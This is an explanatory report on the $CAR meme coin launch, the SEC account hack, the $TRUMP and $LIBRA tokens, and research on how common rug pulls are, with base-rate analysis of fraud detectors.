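When ForkLog published its report, $CAR's market capitalisation was about $134 million, 87% below the peak ForkLog gives. Together, holders could not have sold their tokens for nearly that much. Tokens like this trade against a pool that holds both the token and an established currency, in this case Solana's own coin, SOL. ForkLog reported that the $CAR pool held $2.2 million. If that figure counts both halves, as is usual, the pool held about $1.1 million in SOL, and without new buyers, holders could not have taken out more than that in total.

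On 12 February, Touadéra posted that nobody had hacked his account or faked his video, but a hacker in control of the account could have posted the same thing. A spokesperson for his office gave better confirmation, telling the French news service TF1 Info that the video was real and that the office had only translated it into English, according to Mariblock's *CAR's president confirms legitimacy of memecoin launch* (2025). The token's price rose by more than 20% in a day, Olatunji reported in *CAR Meme Coin Rebounds as President Touadéra Dismisses Hacking Rumors*, although buyers had learned only who was making the offer and nothing new about what they would get for their money.

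### Which warnings were right

Some of the warnings were about whether the launch was authentic, and others were about whether the offer was honest. This report's first section treats these as separate questions.

| Warning | As evidence of a hack or fake | As evidence about the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors flagged the video | Wrong | None |
| The president posted in English, not his usual French | Wrong | None |
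| The website was three days old | Wrong | Weak, though it suggested a hasty project |
| Namecheap and X suspended the site and news account | Wrong | Weak, though buyers lost access to the published plan |
| Other tokens had the same name | Little | Fair, since a buyer could easily pick the wrong one |
| A few wallets held most of the tokens | None | Fair |

The detector results were weaker evidence than the headline figure of 82% suggested. If four detectors each wrongly flag 10% of genuine videos, and their mistakes are independent, 34% of genuine videos will be flagged by at least one. Reporting only the highest of the four scores would therefore raise many false alarms. Mariblock's *$CAR President's memecoin* also misread the scores, reporting that the video was "82% artificial intelligence-generated". The 82% was one detector's estimate of the likelihood of manipulation, and two others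 had found no manipulation.

The two detectors may have been right about the video. If the president's office used software to change his voice or lip movements for the English version, the footage was partly synthetic, but the message was still his. Deepfake detectors can at best identify altered recordings. Politicians now have ordinary reasons to alter their own, so detectors will increasingly flag authentic statements.

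The suspensions may not have been independent evidence either. Namecheap and X have not explained their decisions in any detail. If they acted on user complaints about the detector scores and the new domain, the suspensions only reflected the same suspicions. Yet news reports, including *Is Central African Republic's meme coin legit?* (Poddar, 2025), listed the suspensions as additional reasons for doubt.

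Suspecting a hack was still reasonable, because hackers were often using stolen accounts to promote tokens. On the same Sunday, someone took over the account of Kenya's Directorate of Criminal Investigations to promote a token called $DCI. In the preceding days, hackers had done the same with the accounts of the Tanzanian billionaire Mohammed Dewji and the former Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad. When many of the official accounts announcing tokens have been hacked, an official account is poor evidence that an announcement is authentic.

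Other thieves copied the launch shortly after Touadéra's post, using an account that posed as Félix Tshisekedi, president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to promote a token called $CONGO. The token's creator took the buyers' money and deleted the account. Someone who had concluded from $CAR that presidents do launch meme coins would have been more likely to believe the fake account.

The warning about ownership has held up best. Mariblock noted within a day that three wallets held more than 67% of the tokens in circulation. *Behind the Blockchain* (2025), by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, gives the fullest account of how this happened. Minutes before the launch, a wallet linked to the token's anonymous developer bought 793.1 million of the one billion tokens for about $16,600. At a market capitalisation of $900 million, those tokens were worth $714 million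 on paper.

Within half an hour, the developer moved the tokens to four escrow wallets, which release them gradually. These were presumably the four largest holders that ForkLog listed, which together held 76.5% of the supply. Touadéra's account described the supply as "securely locked". A real lock would have stopped the developer from selling everything at once, so the concentration was less alarming than it looked. But the release schedule was on the website that Namecheap had taken down, and the developer still controlled how many tokens would reach the market.

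Touadéra had said the token would support national development, but the Global Initiative found no evidence that money from token sales had entered the national budget. In May 2025 he signed a decree offering 1,700 hectares of land in exchange for $CAR, which raised the token's price slightly. By November buyers had taken 122 of the 5,900 plots and paid about $38,000. They cannot resell until all the plots are sold, which would take more than twenty years at that rate.

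A small group of traders made large profits almost immediately after the president posted the $CAR token's address. The public record doesn't show whether they or the developer had any connection to him. It is therefore unclear whether $CAR was a scam meant to enrich insiders by deceiving buyers or a badly run project that insiders exploited.

### A false announcement from a real account

The opposite error happened in January 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was about to decide whether to approve funds that hold bitcoin and trade on stock exchanges. On 9 January its verified X account announced that it had approved them, and the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000. SEC chairman Gary Gensler then wrote from his own account that someone had compromised the agency's account, and the price fell by more than $2,000.

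The attackers took over the SEC's X account through its linked phone number, without needing to break into X itself. One of them, Eric Council Jr., used a fake identity card to persuade a phone shop to give him a SIM card for that number, which let his accomplices reset the password. The account had no second login check because SEC staff had asked X to turn it off the previous July after having trouble logging in. Council pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 14 months in prison in May 2025.

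Most of the signals that made $CAR look fake were absent from this post. It came from an established, verified account, used the usual language, and didn't link to a new website or ask for money. Its content was also plausible, and the SEC did approve the funds the next day. A model that judged the post by its text or by the account that sent it would probably not have flagged it.

A reader could have caught the forgery by looking for the order on the SEC's site. The SEC approves such products through formal written orders, which it publishes there, and on 9 January there was no such order. Amazon's checking tool works similarly. For $CAR, the equivalent check was the journalists' call to the president's office, but that took about three days, and a meme coin can lose most of its value in three hours.

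### How a pump-and-dump takes money

In a pump-and-dump, promoters acquire a token cheaply, raise its price by talking it up or trading it among themselves, and then sell to the people they have attracted. A common pricing method on Solana makes the transfer of money easy to follow. A pool holds some SOL and some tokens, and each trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. Buying tokens therefore raises the price, and selling them lowers it.

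Here is an invented example, ignoring fees. The pool starts with 100 SOL and one million tokens.

| Step | SOL in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 SOL |
| The promoter buys 500,000 tokens for 100 SOL | 200 | 500,000 | 0.0004 SOL |
| Latecomers buy 250,000 tokens for 200 SOL | 400 | 250,000 | 0.0016 SOL |
| The promoter sells 500,000 tokens for 267 SOL | 133 | 750,000 | 0.00018 SOL |
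| Latecomers sell 250,000 tokens for 33 SOL | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 SOL |

The promoter gains the 167 SOL that the latecomers lose, because the token has produced nothing. At the peak, the latecomers' tokens appeared to be worth 400 SOL, twice what they had paid, which would have encouraged them to hold on.

Promoters can also raise the price in a small pool very cheaply. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) identified 72 occasions on which one or a few traders did this to an inactive token. The median cost was $54, and in half of the cases the price rose more than sixfold. On a price chart, this looks like sudden demand.

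Promoting a token becomes fraudulent when promoters hide their holdings or their plan to sell, or fake the demand that draws people in. Hype alone isn't a pump-and-dump, since a promoter may sincerely believe in a token, or may say openly that it is a joke and that insiders own most of it. In the example, the figures would be the same if the first buyer were a stranger who happened to buy early and sell at the right time. The ledger records the trades but not what the promoter knew and concealed, so investigators usually also need messages, contracts or testimony.

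Pump.fun's "fair launch" rules bar advance sales and setting aside tokens for creators, but they don't stop creators from buying tokens before other customers do. $CAR's developer bought 79% of the supply this way. *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (2025) nonetheless concludes that fair launches prevent rug pulls, in which the people behind a token sell out or withdraw the pool's money and abandon buyers. The platform also has little reason to object, since it earns fees as money moves from one scheme to the next, as DePaul University's *Pulling Back the Curtain on Rug Pulls* points out.

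### $TRUMP and $LIBRA

Donald Trump had launched his own meme coin, $TRUMP, on 17 January 2025, three days before his inauguration. Many people first assumed that someone had hacked his accounts, but the posts were authentic. Companies connected to the Trump Organization held 80% of the supply, about the same share as $CAR's developer bought, but the token's website disclosed this and gave a schedule for releasing the tokens. It also described the token as an expression of support, not an investment.

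The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis calculated for *The New York Times* that about 813,000 wallets had lost a combined $2 billion within three weeks. The Global Initiative cites a Reuters estimate that the entities behind the token made nearly $100 million in trading fees in its first two weeks. They earned these fees whether the price rose or fell, so they could profit without dumping their tokens.

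Under this report's definition, $TRUMP is harder to call a scam than $CAR, because anyone who read its website knew who owned the tokens and that they came with no promise of profit. Many buyers presumably never read it, and concentrated ownership is dangerous whether or not the owners disclose it. In February 2025, SEC staff said that typical meme coins are not securities. This left buyers without the protection of federal securities law, though prosecutors can still pursue fraud under other laws.

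On 14 February 2025, five days after the $CAR launch, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promoted the $LIBRA token on X. He presented it as a private project to fund small businesses in Argentina. As with $CAR, people wondered whether someone had hacked the account, but the post was real. The token reached a market capitalisation of more than $4 billion and lost over 90% of it within hours. Milei deleted the post and said he had not known the details of the project.

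Nansen, another blockchain analysis firm, found that 86% of the wallets that had gained or lost more than $1,000 on $LIBRA had lost money, $251 million in all. Hayden Davis, an American who helped to launch the token, denied that it was a rug pull and said he was holding about $100 million of the proceeds. In *Early Wallet Behavior and Transparency in Meme Coin Markets*, Baran, Kéri and Koturić (2025) studied $LIBRA, $TRUMP and $MELANIA, the token of Trump's wife, and found that a small group of early or advantaged buyers took most of the profits.

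Official inquiries into Milei's role reached different conclusions because they addressed different questions. In June 2025, Argentina's Anti-Corruption Office found that he had not broken public ethics rules, since he had posted as a private person. In November, a committee of the lower house called his help essential to an alleged fraud and asked Congress to consider whether he had committed misconduct in office. After buyers sued in New York, a judge froze about $58 million in May and released it in August, doubting that they would win.

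The word "authentic" is ambiguous here. Milei wrote the post, but in the Anti-Corruption Office's view he was not writing on behalf of the Argentine presidency. Many buyers probably saw no difference, since the account belonged to a sitting president and the project was supposedly for Argentina's benefit. $CAR had a closer connection to the state because a state-owned minerals company, COMIGEM, helped to launch it, but the Global Initiative found no information that COMIGEM had directly benefited.

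### How common manipulation is among meme coins

Nearly all bank alerts are genuine, but genuine meme coins may be rare. The measured rate of manipulation among meme coins depends greatly on how manipulation is defined.

| Tokens studied | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100,063 new Solana tokens, first half of 2025 (Chen and colleagues) | Trading patterns typical of a rug pull | 76% |
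| 53,546 test tokens on the Raydium exchange (Li and colleagues) | Pool lost 99% of its value, or the token was idle for 80% of its life | 82% |
| 4.8 million test tokens on Pump.fun (Li and colleagues) | The same | 61% |
| 707 tokens that more than doubled in three months (Mongardini and Mei) | Any suspicious sign, including concentrated ownership | 83% |
| The same 707 tokens | Fake trading or cheap price inflation | 44% |
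| The same 707 tokens | A strict pump-and-dump test | 8% |
| Launches on Pump.fun (Manning) | Developers secretly funded wallets to buy at launch | Up to 1.75% |

The second and third rows come from *Catching the Rug* (Li, Nott-Whaley and colleagues, 2026). Its label counts tokens that people simply stopped trading as rug pulls, including joke tokens that failed. However, the paper leaves out tokens that had already met the definition within five minutes, which lowers the rate.

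Mongardini and Mei describe their 83% figure as evidence of manipulation, but for 273 of the 584 suspicious tokens the only sign was an anomaly such as a few wallets holding much of the supply, which makes manipulation easier but doesn't prove that it happened. Their 44% figure counts tokens whose trading records contained signs of manipulation. Their pump-and-dump test misses slower schemes because it requires a 50% price rise and a surge in trading within a day, followed by a sharp fall.

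The last row is from Manning (2025), *How Solana Meme Coin Snipers on Pump.fun Manipulate Markets*. It covers only one technique, and only cases where analysts could trace money from the developer to the buyer, so it is a minimum for manipulation on the platform.

Chen and colleagues' rate is probably the best available, although it also rests on behaviour, not proof of intent. They excluded Pump.fun tokens that never got a trading pool. Of the 76,469 tokens they labelled as rug pulls, they classed 60,402 as pump-and-dumps. In another 15,606, the creators withdrew the pool's money, and in the remaining 461 they froze tokens so that buyers could not sell them.

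Three researchers then checked 382 of the labelled tokens by hand and found one error, a token that its community had revived. They also found nine missed rug pulls among 100 unlabelled tokens. But they mostly checked whether a token's history fitted the definition, and a fad that attracted honest buyers and died within a day could fit it too. The 0.26% error rate therefore measures how consistently the team applied its labels, not how often the creators meant to cheat.

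### Clearing the rare fair token

If the 76% figure is roughly right, rug pulls are so common among new tokens that even flagging at random would be right about three-quarters of the time. The hypothetical detector in the first section, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, had a precision of 9% on ordinary messages. Among 1,000 new tokens, 764 of them rug pulls, it would flag about 726 rug pulls and two fair tokens, so 99.7% of its flags would be right.

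The difficulty is now with the tokens the detector clears. It would clear 234 fair tokens and 38 rug pulls, so one in seven cleared tokens would be a rug pull, compared with one scam in 20,000 cleared ordinary messages. A weaker detector, with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, would still have 93% precision, but 45% of the tokens it cleared would be rug pulls. To bring a token's probability of being a rug pull below 5%, a buyer would need evidence about 60 times as common among fair tokens as among rug pulls.

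Existing software falls far short of that. Li and colleagues trained models on the first five minutes of a token's trading to predict whether it would meet their definition of a rug pull within an hour. Their best F1 score was 0.79 on Pump.fun tokens and 0.75 on Raydium tokens, while calling every token a rug pull would score 0.76 and 0.90. Models trained only on one exchange's tokens did about as well as chance on the other's. Li and colleagues say the models are not ready for real use.

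A working website might help distinguish fair tokens from rug pulls. Chen and colleagues found one for only about 3,200 (4%) of the tokens they labelled as rug pulls. If 80% of fair tokens had one, working sites would be about 19 times as common among fair tokens as among rug pulls. That would be strong evidence for now, but a website costs very little, and thieves would build more if buyers relied on this sign. This test would also have counted against $CAR, whose site Namecheap took down, and in favor of $TRUMP, on which buyers lost $2 billion.

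A token's survival is harder to fake. In a sample of 117 confirmed rug pulls, the median token lasted about 17 minutes, while a comparison group of 65 established tokens had a median age of more than a year. But of the unlabelled tokens that the checkers agreed were not rug pulls, only about 15% were still trading normally six months later, which implies a survival rate of roughly 3% for all the new tokens. Buyers who wait that long also miss the early price rise that most meme coin buyers hope for.

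A cautious person can stay away without solving this problem. A false positive only means passing up a bet on which buyers as a group can't profit, because the gains come from other buyers and fees take a share. C_FP is therefore close to zero, and so is the threshold for staying away. An exchange or domain registrar faces a different decision, because blocking a fair token harms its creator and existing holders.

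Presidential launches are rare, but each can do far more damage than the usual fraud. Chen and colleagues traced at least $151 million in profits from the 76,469 tokens, or about $2,000 a token. By Nansen's count, buyers of $LIBRA alone lost $251 million. A check of the sender would have passed that token's announcement.
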